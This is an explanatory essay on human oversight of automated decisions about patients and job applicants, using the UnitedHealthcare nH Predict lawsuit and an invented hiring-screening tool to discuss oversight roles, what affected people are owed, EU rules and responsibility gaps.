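# Human oversight of automated decisions about patients, applicants and other third parties, and who answers for them

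## The parties to an automated decision about someone else

Organisations use software to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as whether an insurer keeps paying for a patient's care, which applicants get an interview and who gets a loan. Some of this software is artificial intelligence (AI) in the current sense and some is fairly plain statistics, and the people affected usually can't tell which. Human oversight is the standard safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. Someone monitors the system and its outputs, and intervenes when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. This definition leaves open who that person is and on whose behalf they monitor the system, which matters most when the decision affects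 someone who neither operates nor supervises it.

### A patient and a discharge date

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to a lawsuit described in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, he spent a month in a skilled nursing facility before his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, judged him safe to go home, although his physical therapist was still recording paralysed and weak muscles. He appealed and lost. He stayed in the facility for another year, until his death, and paid about $150,000.

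Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people. Another company in the insurer's group, naviHealth, managed members' care after they left hospital and had a tool called nH Predict. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer let this estimate determine when payment stopped, and set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days.

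UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid and maintains that only physicians refuse cover, case by case, on Medicare criteria and without relying on the tool. No court has decided who is right, and in August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over pre-trial motions. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) opposes the insurer's attempt to amend its pleading more than a year after the deadline.

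Lokken is the *affected person*, the one the decision is about. The *users*, who work with the tool's output, are naviHealth's care coordinators, roughly 2,000 nurses, therapists and other licensed staff who are allowed to approve cover but not to refuse it. A *reviewer* is someone whose job is to check a system's outputs, with the power to change or stop them. The closest fit is naviHealth's medical directors, about 122 physicians who handle any case that might end in an *adverse decision*, one that refuses or removes something the affected person wants or needs. On the company's account, though, they examine the patient's file and not the tool's estimate. naviHealth is the *provider*, which developed and supplies the tool. UnitedHealthcare is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it on people, although the staff who work with it are naviHealth's and both companies belong to the same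 corporate group.

The remaining party is the *product owner*, who decides what a system is for, how to configure it, and when it ships or stops. The provider and the deployer may each have one. In the Lokken case, product owners have been the hardest party to identify. The suit began in November 2023, and in early 2026 the plaintiffs were still asking a judge to make the insurer identify the people who had designed and approved nH Predict. The insurer objected that the request was irrelevant. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the insurer to name those people and the members of its internal AI Review Board, but let it withhold the tool's source code, data and rules.

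### What changes when the decision is about someone else

A driver with a satnav chose it herself, can see when it gives her a bad route, and can switch it off. Much of the pressure that keeps ordinary products tolerable comes from users like her. Lokken was not in that position. He had bought an insurance plan, and its wording gave him no reason to think about software. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes the plan's statement that the insurer's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive".

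He could not see the output either. The plaintiffs allege that when patients and their doctors ask for the nH Predict report, staff refuse and call the information proprietary. UnitedHealth Group itself says that members receive a notice when their nursing-facility cover is ending, but get a detailed explanation of the decision only after they appeal.

A refusal letter reads the same whether the refusal was right or wrong, so someone who does not challenge a wrong refusal will probably never find out. Most people do not challenge refusals, though how many do is less clear than the headlines suggest. The plaintiffs claim that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a widely repeated figure, but they cite research on a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered,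 a newsletter critical of the industry, reports that people appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals of advance approval in 2023. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Nobody knows how many of the remaining refusals were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

Going elsewhere often doesn't help the person affected by the decision. A patient halfway through rehabilitation can hardly switch insurers that week, and the plaintiffs describe the real choice as paying for care or going without it. A job applicant can apply elsewhere but still misses out on that job.

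The coordinator, the medical director and the product owner could each correct a mistake, but none of them will be at home unable to stand because of it. Even if they care about the patient, an error has few consequences for them unless somebody creates some, through an appeal, an audit or a manager who asks. An insurer may even save money on a wrong refusal, at least until an appeal reverses it. Some deployers don't have that incentive. An employer that screens out good applicants loses good staff and would presumably like to know about it, but it may not notice.

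### An invented employer

Since the facts about nH Predict are in dispute, a made-up case is easier to reason with. In this one, an employer receives 10,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them from suitable people. It licenses a screening tool from a software vendor, and the tool recommends rejecting 8,000 applications, including 600 from suitable people. A recruiter reviews the recommended rejections and can overturn any of them.

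| | Suitable | Not suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends rejection | 600 | 7,400 | 8,000 |
| Tool lets the application through | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The vendor can truthfully advertise that the tool sorts 88% of applications correctly. The recruiter, if she reads every file in her queue, will find a mistake in 7.5% of them. The figure that matters to the applicant is the 30% chance that the tool will put a suitable person in the rejection pile. The employer still has 1,400 suitable people to choose from, so it may fill every vacancy without suspecting that it missed another 600.

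The applicants here are the affected people, and the recruiter is both user and reviewer. The vendor is the provider, and the employer is the deployer. The two product owners are the manager at the vendor who decided what the score should measure and the employer's head of recruitment, who bought the tool, set the cut-off that sends 8,000 applications to the rejection pile, and can switch the tool off.

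### Five senses of "responsible"

One of the 600 applicants had a two-year gap in her employment. The tool marked her down for it, the recruiter clicked "reject", and she got the standard email. Who is responsible for her rejection? People use "responsible" to mean at least five different things, and many arguments about AI make no progress because the speakers switch between those meanings.

One sense of responsibility is causal. The tool's score, the vendor's choice of training data, the cut-off and the recruiter's click all helped cause the applicant's rejection. Software can be responsible in this sense, just as ice on a road can be responsible for a crash.

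Having a duty in advance is different. Before the first application arrived, somebody had, or should have had, the job of checking how the tool treats people with career gaps. That duty exists whether or not anything goes wrong, and someone who neglects it may cause no harm only through luck.

*Answerability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to the person it affects, and to correct it if it is wrong. It can fall on someone who had no part in the decision. If the head of recruitment leaves after a decision is made, the applicant can still expect an explanation from the new head.

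Blame is a judgment that somebody did wrong and deserves reproach for it, so it depends on what they knew and what they could have done. A recruiter who has ten seconds for each file and can't see the reasons behind the score deserves little blame for a bad decision. She is blamed anyway because she is the person closest to the decision, which puts her in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

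*Liability* is the legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. A company can be liable even if nobody in it deserves blame, and some people who deserve blame never face a court ruling. Liability can also depend on a narrow question. In February 2025 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims in the Lokken case because federal Medicare law displaces them. The remaining contract question is whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The answer does not depend on whether Lokken needed the care.

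### In, on and out of the loop

Organisations that want to reassure people about automated decisions tend to promise "a human in the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to define the phrase exactly by asking what happens if the human does nothing. A person is *in the loop* when the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* when the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. They do not define *out of the loop*, but the term would naturally describe a process in which no human has either role.

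Suppose no rejection email leaves the employer until the recruiter clicks. She is in the loop. If instead the emails go out after 48 hours unless she stops them, she is on it, and if they go out the moment the score comes in, she is out of it. In the first two set-ups her screen might look exactly the same. The difference lies in the files she never opens, which sit in a queue under the first arrangement and turn into rejections under the second. (An applicant who never hears back may not think much of the distinction.)

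Some people on the loop can act before a decision takes effect. Others go through the logs afterwards and adjust the system, or set limits on it beforehand and revise them as results come in. Baum and Laux separate these cases by whether the reviewer can still stop the decision, not by delay as such, so a batch of rejections that waits for Friday's review belongs with the first kind. The difference matters greatly to the affected person. Reviewers might discover the penalty for career gaps in a monthly audit and remove it, which would benefit next year's applicants, but the woman whom the employer has already turned away gets nothing unless someone reconsiders her application.

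Baum and Laux require an overseer to be systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risks. Holding one of the positions above does not by itself meet these requirements. A recruiter who must approve 8,000 rejections, and approves them all without reading, meets the definition of being in the loop because the process stops without her. But all 600 suitable applicants still get the rejection email.

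The Lokken case has the same gap. Even if UnitedHealth Group is right that a physician is in the loop for every refusal, that doesn't settle whether anybody was overseeing nH Predict. According to the filing, care coordinators also use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to stay, although they ultimately set the dates using clinical judgment. So the estimate may influence when a physician reviews a case without being part of the physician's reasons.

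Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as being on the loop. They reason that someone whose action the process needs is a working part of it and will struggle to stand back from it. This definition is partly a stipulation, and they present it as a proposal rather than a description of how people use the term. A radiologist who corrects an AI-drafted report counts as a real-time overseer for Gaube and colleagues, but she is also a gate if the report cannot go out without her signature. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they treat the combination as a design problem because it invites conflicts of interest and *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it or against one's own evidence.

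The invented recruiter is in this position. They suggest two remedies, an interface that shows her where her judgment departs from an independent benchmark and a second, independent person at a different level. Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Laux, describe three such levels: people who correct single outputs in real time, people who examine the system's behaviour in aggregate and redesign it, and people who enforce legal and contractual obligations. The second level seems indispensable in hiring, because even a conscientious recruiter who opens files one at a time will have trouble noticing that the system deducts points for career gaps. Someone who compares a few thousand outcomes has a fair chance of noticing it. Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

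### Two European laws

Much of the legal argument about these roles concerns two EU regulations, neither of which applies to Lokken's case in the United States. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers how organisations handle personal data. Its Article 22 restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux think a perfunctory human check could be enough to avoid that restriction.

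The AI Act regulates AI systems themselves and places duties on their providers and deployers. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, these include a duty to make effective human oversight possible. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as the law firm Cooley explains, its obligations take effect in stages. The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, is 2 December 2027. The trade body Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, such as medical devices. If the invented employer were in the EU, it would have to comply with the GDPR today, but the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to its screening tool for about fourteen months.

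## Working out who is affected and what they are owed

An employer can comply with the GDPR and still treat its 8,000 rejected applicants badly. Before it assigns anyone to review the screening tool, it needs some idea of what people can fairly demand from an organisation that uses a fallible tool to make decisions about them. Philosophers and lawyers have defended at least five such claims: to a competent decision, to a decision based on relevant grounds, to an explanation of the reasons, to a hearing, and to somebody who answers for the result.

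### Where the claims come from

A patient who consents to an operation accepts a risk that a surgeon has described to her, for a benefit she expects to receive. The applicant with the two-year career gap consented only to compete for a job. Nobody told her how often the tool rejects suitable people, and if most employers in her field use similar tools, she can't avoid that risk without leaving the field.

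Lack of consent can't be enough to make the risk wrongful, though, because every method of choosing among 10,000 applicants makes mistakes. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points to criminal trials, where a standard of proof "beyond reasonable doubt" implies that society tolerates some wrongful convictions. He concludes that an error does not automatically wrong the person who suffers it. She can still ask whether anyone could justify the risk to her. This is close to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test of whether the people living under a rule could reasonably reject it. An applicant could reasonably reject a tool that nobody had tried out on people like her, but hardly one that makes fewer errors than the alternatives and whose errors somebody works to reduce. So she has a claim to competence, meaning reasonable care over the error rate, but not to a guaranteed correct result.

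A model's competence depends on which errors count. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of a bank that wants its credit model to reject risky borrowers, even if it also rejects some who would have repaid. The model may do exactly what the bank wants, but a borrower who would have repaid has no reason to call it accurate. The invented employer made a similar choice when it set its cut-off, and suitable people were rejected as a result.

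The claim to be judged on relevant grounds comes from procedural fairness. People who compete under a common rule can expect it to fit the purpose of the decision. A career gap might predict in the vendor's data that someone will leave early and still be a bad ground, because it mostly picks out people who have been ill or have raised children. Susienka's own example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. It wrongly rated black defendants high-risk more often, and wrongly rated white defendants low-risk more often, because some of its data served as proxies for race. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach go further and argue that relying on predictive systems is procedurally unjust wherever there is background structural injustice, if the systems operate without intervention. On that view,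 many hiring tools would be unjust to use, although the condition leaves some room for an employer that actively corrects them.

Respect for the individual supports the claims to reasons and a hearing. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people "duties of consideration", which cover both what they make the effort to learn about a person and how they act on it. An employer that can't tell what information its tool used will struggle to show that it considered the person at all. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, warns that chatbots can now simulate a chain of reasoning for any outcome, and argues that in many cases a human should have to state the reasons, in response to the arguments the applicant made.

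Another, more practical argument for a hearing is that it can correct errors. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, lost out on federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when an official chose to check. Taylor had information that the system lacked, and a hearing would have let her present it. Other writers value a hearing even when it doesn't change the decision. Huq cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw for the view that people need to explain and justify themselves, and that losing the chance to do so denies their self-worth.

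The demand for somebody who answers for a decision is perhaps the least controversial of the five. Ali Shah, a consultant who used to work for the UK's data-protection regulator, describes it on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast as central to the "social covenant" that lets people rely on a business or a service. Susienka asks for more. She thinks a person whom a court sends to prison for life, or whose insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their life and who delivers the news. She calls this bearing the moral weight. A head of recruitment who reads no files but will explain and correct any mistake would meet Shah's demand but not Susienka's.

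### Is a human decision itself owed?

Many governments have more or less assumed that people are owed a human decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, calls requiring human oversight a centrepiece of worldwide efforts to regulate government algorithms. Huq thinks the assumption is mistaken. His argument is about decisions that government officials, not private companies, make in bulk with plenty of past data to predict from. Because humans shape every predictive tool in advance, he takes a "right to a human decision" to mean a right to human judgment after the machine has classified somebody.

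Huq then looks for a justification for the right, and rejects accuracy first. He argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks either could do, and that adding a person afterwards tends to make things worse. From 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. Studies of probation officers who overrode risk scores found that the overrides reduced accuracy. This evidence is weaker against a hearing than against an official's hunch, because none of those officers was responding to someone like Catherine Taylor with proof that the file was about another person.

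Huq responds that if refused people can appeal to a human, the appellants will include people whom the machine refused correctly. He adds that money and education will influence who appeals, and that reviewers cannot easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a short restatement of his view in Psyche, gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents persuading flawed officials to raise grades that were rightly low.

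In the example of the invented employer, whether appeals reduce errors depends on who appeals. Suppose a second recruiter hears the appeals, correctly restoring 80% of the suitable applicants who come to her and mistakenly restoring 10% of the unsuitable ones. If all 8,000 rejected applicants appeal, she restores 480 suitable people and 740 unsuitable ones, so total errors rise by 260. If half of the suitable applicants appeal and only a tenth of the unsuitable ones do, she restores 240 and 74 respectively, and errors fall by 166. Huq's worry is therefore justified for some appeal systems, but not all. These totals also treat both kinds of error as equal. An unnecessary interview takes an hour of the employer's time, whereas in a bail case, as Huq points out, a mistaken release can lead to a violent crime.

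The high success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals might mean that insurers wrongly refused a lot of care, that reviewers gave way to persistent people, or both.

Huq argues that dignity doesn't justify a right to a human decision either. Being ranked in two minutes by an official who may simply dislike you can be more humiliating than a form on a screen. He doubts that the wish for a human is much more than an aesthetic preference. He suggests that people are owed a *well-calibrated* machine decision. By this he means, in outline, one made by a tool that doesn't rest on flawed training data, meets common industry standards of performance, and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical sense, in which a model is calibrated when the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. For Taylor, it means audits and a better background check, because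 a human who corrected only her case would leave the bad database in place for everyone else.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human involvement on other grounds. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide *individual justice*, the assessment of each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. A predictive model gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded features. Recording more features makes these groups smaller, but the model still scores each person as a member of a group. One applicant spent her two-year gap running her dead brother's business until she could sell it. The form probably has no field for that, but a person who hears about it can judge what it shows about her.

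Huq replies that many rules deliberately exclude such facts. If the law lists five conditions for a benefit, a sixth fact doesn't matter, however moving it is, and if a relevant factor is missing from the data, somebody should add it. Adding factors works when they recur, but it doesn't help with the dead brother's business, since there will never be enough cases to learn from. Binns admits two difficulties with his own position. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and human judgment may reach some people and not others. The second difficulty is close to Huq's point about who appeals.

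Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to the whole comparison of error rates. Automated decisions lean on what is quantifiable and drop the rest, so the machine may be answering a different question from the one the human was asked. They also think that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be. But they offer no easy comfort to defenders of human review, because they accept that people often perform badly when they check algorithmic output. Susienka would keep the human even if the machine were always right, since on her view a correct decision that nobody took responsibility for still fails to respect the person. (She cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, which gets him backwards.)

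The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Huq himself rules out machines for decisions with an ethical component, so the disagreement depends largely on how many decisions have one. Checking whether an address matches a record has no ethical component, but deciding whether a frail patient is "safe" to go home does, because somebody has to say how much risk of a fall is acceptable and who should bear it.

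Huq's alternative is also hard for an affected person to use, because showing that a tool is badly calibrated would require evidence about thousands of other cases. The plaintiffs in the Lokken case struggled to get even the designers' names. Accepting in advance that a tool will make some errors is also different from declining to fix one that somebody has pointed out. The law is not entirely firm on this, though. Huq notes that the US Supreme Court has left open whether even a convicted person's actual innocence gives him a federal right.

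On balance, the arguments seem to show that affected people are owed both a system that somebody tests and repairs and a person who can correct a mistake once they have shown it. The arguments don't establish that a human must make every decision.

### Patients, applicants and insurance members

How much weight these claims carry depends on the relationship. A doctor owes loyalty to her patient. She is supposed to pursue his interests, including when he doesn't know what they are, and if a tool recommends early discharge it is her job to doubt it on his behalf. Susienka builds her argument on roles of this sort, in which a duty of care exists before any decision comes up. In most treatment decisions no other patient stands to lose if the doctor gets it right. (Organs and intensive-care beds are exceptions.)

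An employer owes an applicant no such loyalty. It may put its own interests first and hire the person it expects to do the job best. It does owe her fair consideration, which means actually reading what she sent and judging all applicants on the same relevant grounds. If the reviewer favours her out of sympathy, someone else loses the job and never learns why. Susienka's argument is therefore weaker here, because the recruiter has no prior duty of care to 10,000 strangers, although a year out of work can do as much damage as many illnesses.

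Insurance fits neither description well. An insurer's medical directors work for the payer, and their job is to decide whether the plan covers the care. A patient told that "a doctor looked at your case" might still reasonably hear a promise of loyalty. Susienka's example of a refused life-saving treatment involves the patient's relationship with the insurer's doctor rather than with their own, so it needs a separate argument.

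A health insurer owes a member more than fair consideration, because he has paid for coverage, often years before he needed it. It must apply the terms it sold him honestly and resolve real doubts on the medical evidence, not the cost. Other members have a stake too, because unnecessary care raises everyone's premiums, but that stake is spread over many people, and no particular member loses a bed when a claim succeeds. The insurer's reviewer should tell the patient whom she works for, and the patient's own doctor has to remain his advocate.

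### What affected people say they want

Preferences are evidence about what people value, but they can't by themselves show what anyone is owed, and they are easy to misread. Huq cites a 2018 survey by the consultancy Accenture in which a majority of patients preferred treatment by a doctor in person to virtual care. That result is fairly old, and it doesn't show whether patients prefer human decisions to automated ones, since virtual care may well mean a human doctor on a video call. It also isn't evidence about who should refuse to pay for treatment. Huq also quotes a 2018 study of how people judge algorithmic decisions, in which some participants found the "very idea" of an important decision based on past data unfair.

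In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer of them. Residents may have distrusted the tool or the city government that ran it, and in Flint that distrust would be understandable. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), which is sympathetic to Huq, suggests that preferences for human decisions may in time give way to demands for AI decisions.

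People's answers also depend on how the choice is presented. Johann Laux, on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, describes studies in which people trusted an AI system more when researchers told them there was a human in the loop. He adds that such trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Asking "Would you like a human to decide?" encourages people to say yes. An organisation that wants to know what its applicants or members prefer should therefore tell them the error rate, the waiting time and the chance of a correction under each arrangement. It should ask people who were refused as well as those who got what they asked for.

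### Listing the people affected

The practical work begins with the decision and not with the software. Someone writes down every decision that the tool influences, including indirect ones such as when a physician next looks at a case, and follows each one to the people who gain or lose by it. For each group the list should record what is at stake, whether the group would notice an error, whether anyone could reverse it in time, and who speaks for the group inside the organisation. For the two running cases it might begin like this:

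| Group | Stake | Would they notice an error? | Reversible? | Who could speak for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient whose cover ends early | Recovery, savings | Possibly, but not its cause | Money yes, lost recovery often not | His own doctor, a patient advocate |
| Relatives who take over his care | Income, health | Rarely as an error in a tool | Hardly | A carers' organisation |
| Suitable applicant in the rejection pile | An interview, perhaps the job | No | Only until somebody else gets the job | Nobody, unless the employer appoints someone |
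| Applicants with career gaps | Repeated rejection | Only in aggregate figures | The rule yes, past vacancies no | A group representing parents or disabled workers |
| Applicant who narrowly made the shortlist | Her place, if an appeal succeeds | No | Rarely | The person who sets the appeal rules |

"They can appeal" is not a satisfactory entry in the last column, because some people are much less likely to appeal than others. When the affected person can't see an error and it can't be undone, the organisation has to look for it, because no complaint will arrive in time. Someone with the power to act must also be responsible for each row. Whether that should be the product owner is a separate question.

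Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides a usable model. It requires certain deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the categories of people likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, and update the assessment when the facts change.

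The article covers only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Once the postponed high-risk duties apply, a city council that screened job applicants with the invented tool would have to do the assessment, but the invented private employer would not, even if the tool and the applicants were identical. A health insurer would have to assess its pricing model, but not a tool that helps decide when to stop paying for an existing member's care, unless the insurer was covered for another reason, such as running a public scheme on an authority's behalf. Organisations that the article doesn't cover can still do the assessment voluntarily.

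They should copy it and also consult the people affected. Article 27 does not require the deployer to do this, and the Act's preamble only suggests involving those people's representatives where appropriate. Shah says on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that his main lesson from working as a regulator was to ask whether an organisation had placed the individual at the heart of its deliberation. An employer will find it hard to show that it has done so if it has never spoken to a rejected applicant.

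Leaving those people out is an easy mistake, because "user" is the normal word for whoever a product is meant to serve. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) aims to turn a White House statement of principles into advice for practitioners. It says that users should be able to refuse an automated system and ask for a human alternative. It calls this relatively straightforward to implement, by adding an option to select a human operator. That suits a bank customer talking to a chatbot, but Lokken had no screen on which to select such an option.

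Suppose the invented employer fills in its assessment on this pattern and lists its recruiters as the people affected. Their stake is time and workload. They notice the 600 unsuitable applicants whom the tool let through, because they have to interview them. The 600 suitable applicants whom the tool rejected cause the recruiters no trouble, so they never enter the assessment. The employer adds a button for requesting a human alternative and puts it on the recruiter's screen. If it then raises the cut-off to spare its recruiters more bad interviews, the assessment will show an improvement even though more suitable applicants will be rejected.

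## Finding where responsibility would be lost

Suppose the employer corrects its assessment to include the rejected applicants, and the woman with the two-year career gap then writes to ask who is responsible for her rejection. The recruiter says she went by the score. The head of recruitment says the vendor built the tool, and the vendor says its customers make their own hiring decisions. All of them may be telling the truth, but the applicant still has nobody to talk to about her rejection.

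Responsibility can be lost in several ways, which call for different remedies. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong, or many people each did something slightly wrong. Sometimes a person who could hardly have prevented the mistake, such as a recruiter, takes the blame.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that some harms leave nobody to blame comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

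1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. The maker or operator of a machine controls it only as far as they can predict what it will do.
3. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do in a given situation.
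4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold any human responsible for a growing class of harms. He also relies on a mostly unstated premise, that the machine can't bear the responsibility itself.

Ordinary machines fit the first two premises well. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she takes over responsibility along with control. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the candle's owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible, as in Matthias's example of a technician remotely steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute delay on the radio signal. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames her, and society bears the cost.

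Learning machines are supposed to make that exception common. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that adjust to traffic by trial and error, so some errors are a necessary part of how they work. If a lift strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias's medical example is closer to Lokken's situation. A program diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist, and its programmer has deliberately made it err towards false alarms. A healthy patient wrongly diagnosed with cancer may suffer badly, but Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame a programmer who did his best, if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand.

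This argument may carry over only partly to a screening tool. The vendor can't predict each applicant's score, but it only needs to know whether career gaps lower scores. It can test this by running the same applications twice, once with the gap and once without. Matthias anticipates this kind of reply and objects that statistics on how well lifts usually perform can't rule out errors, so they don't settle who is responsible for one. That seems right for a freak result, but a penalty for career gaps affects everyone with a gap until someone removes it.

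Matthias is also too ready to call supervision impossible. He does so even when the obstacle is economic, which may be fair in a village without a pathologist. But the invented employer could have a person read all 8,000 files in the rejection pile. At ten minutes per file, this would take one recruiter about eight months, compared with 22 hours at ten seconds per file. Not paying for those eight months is a decision someone at the employer made, perhaps for good reasons.

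### Does the gap exist?

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes philosophers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who accept them and worry. Daniel Tigard, one of the doubters, observes in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that pessimists want to scale back or halt AI because of the gap, while optimists look for ways to bridge it. He rejects their shared assumption that the technology creates a gap.

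*The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that some harms are blameless, and that blame for the rest is appropriate but indirect, falling on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. On this view, the real problem is machines that carry more risk than is morally acceptable.

According to *In the loop, out of sync*, a conference paper on how people assign blame, the philosophers Köhler, Roughley and Sauer argue that two familiar standards of fault deal with the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. These are negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, and recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The career-gap penalty supports their argument. A vendor that never tested for the penalty was probably negligent, and one that saw it in test results and shipped the tool anyway was reckless. Both judgments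 can be made even if nobody predicted what would happen to this particular applicant.

Peter Königs (2022) grants that gaps may occur but sees little reason to worry about them. His critic Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), quotes him as holding that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm "clearly is blameworthy", however autonomous the machine was. For Königs, an engineer can't excuse herself by saying that her vehicle acts unpredictably, because she could have done more to foresee and limit the risk. On this view, a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious.

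Champagne has two objections. The first is that responsibility is a good thing, so its absence is a problem by definition. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the problem is large. The second is that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does, so the engineer has nothing to be negligent about. This requires a very strict idea of autonomy, close to free will. Champagne accepts that nobody has built such a robot yet, and that a machine isn't truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular act. A screening tool whose vendor chose what to measure and whose owner set the cut-off falls far short of this standard. So even Champagne, who defends the idea of a responsibility gap, gives little reason to think that it covers automated hiring.

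Some errors will still be nobody's fault. Suppose the vendor ran the paired test and the employer compared outcomes across groups, but the tool still rejected the woman who had run her dead brother's business, for a reason nobody could reasonably have discovered. Someone can still read her letter, explain what happened and reconsider her application.

Matthias obscures this by treating several kinds of responsibility together, including the ability to explain oneself, liability to blame, and legal liability. A person plausibly needs control over a decision to be blamed for it, but not to be answerable for it. A new head of recruitment, for example, has to answer for decisions made under her predecessor. An employer may be right that nobody was at fault for a rejection, but it still has to answer for the decision.

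Königs thinks the most compelling worry is about incentives, since people who will never have to answer for a harm are under no pressure to reduce it. Champagne proposes requiring the people who release a machine to accept the consequences publicly and in advance. That seems sensible whether or not he is right about the responsibility gap.

### Many hands

It is probably more common for several people to each be a little at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this *problem of many hands* in 1980. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, pointing out that software is usually built by groups, often with components that other groups made. She also noted that vendors claimed strong property rights in their programs while disclaiming nearly all accountability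 for them, even when a defect directly caused harm.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem has changed since the 1990s, when vendors put the components together and sold a finished product. Many components now stay on their makers' computers, and customers send data to them and get results back. Each maker keeps control of its own part and can change it at any time.

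Suppose the invented vendor rents its CV reader, the part that turns a CV into dates and job titles, from another company. An update changes how the CV reader counts the months between jobs, and the penalty applicants receive for career gaps doubles, although nobody at the vendor or the employer has changed anything. The employer may not know that the CV-reader company exists, and that company may not know that anyone uses its output to reject people.

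Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each firm can see its *accountability horizon*. A firm generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step beyond. This is a serious problem for impact assessments like the one in Article 27 of the AI Act. To assess a system properly, someone must know both how it was built and how people use it, and Cobbe and colleagues think that in many cases nobody does.

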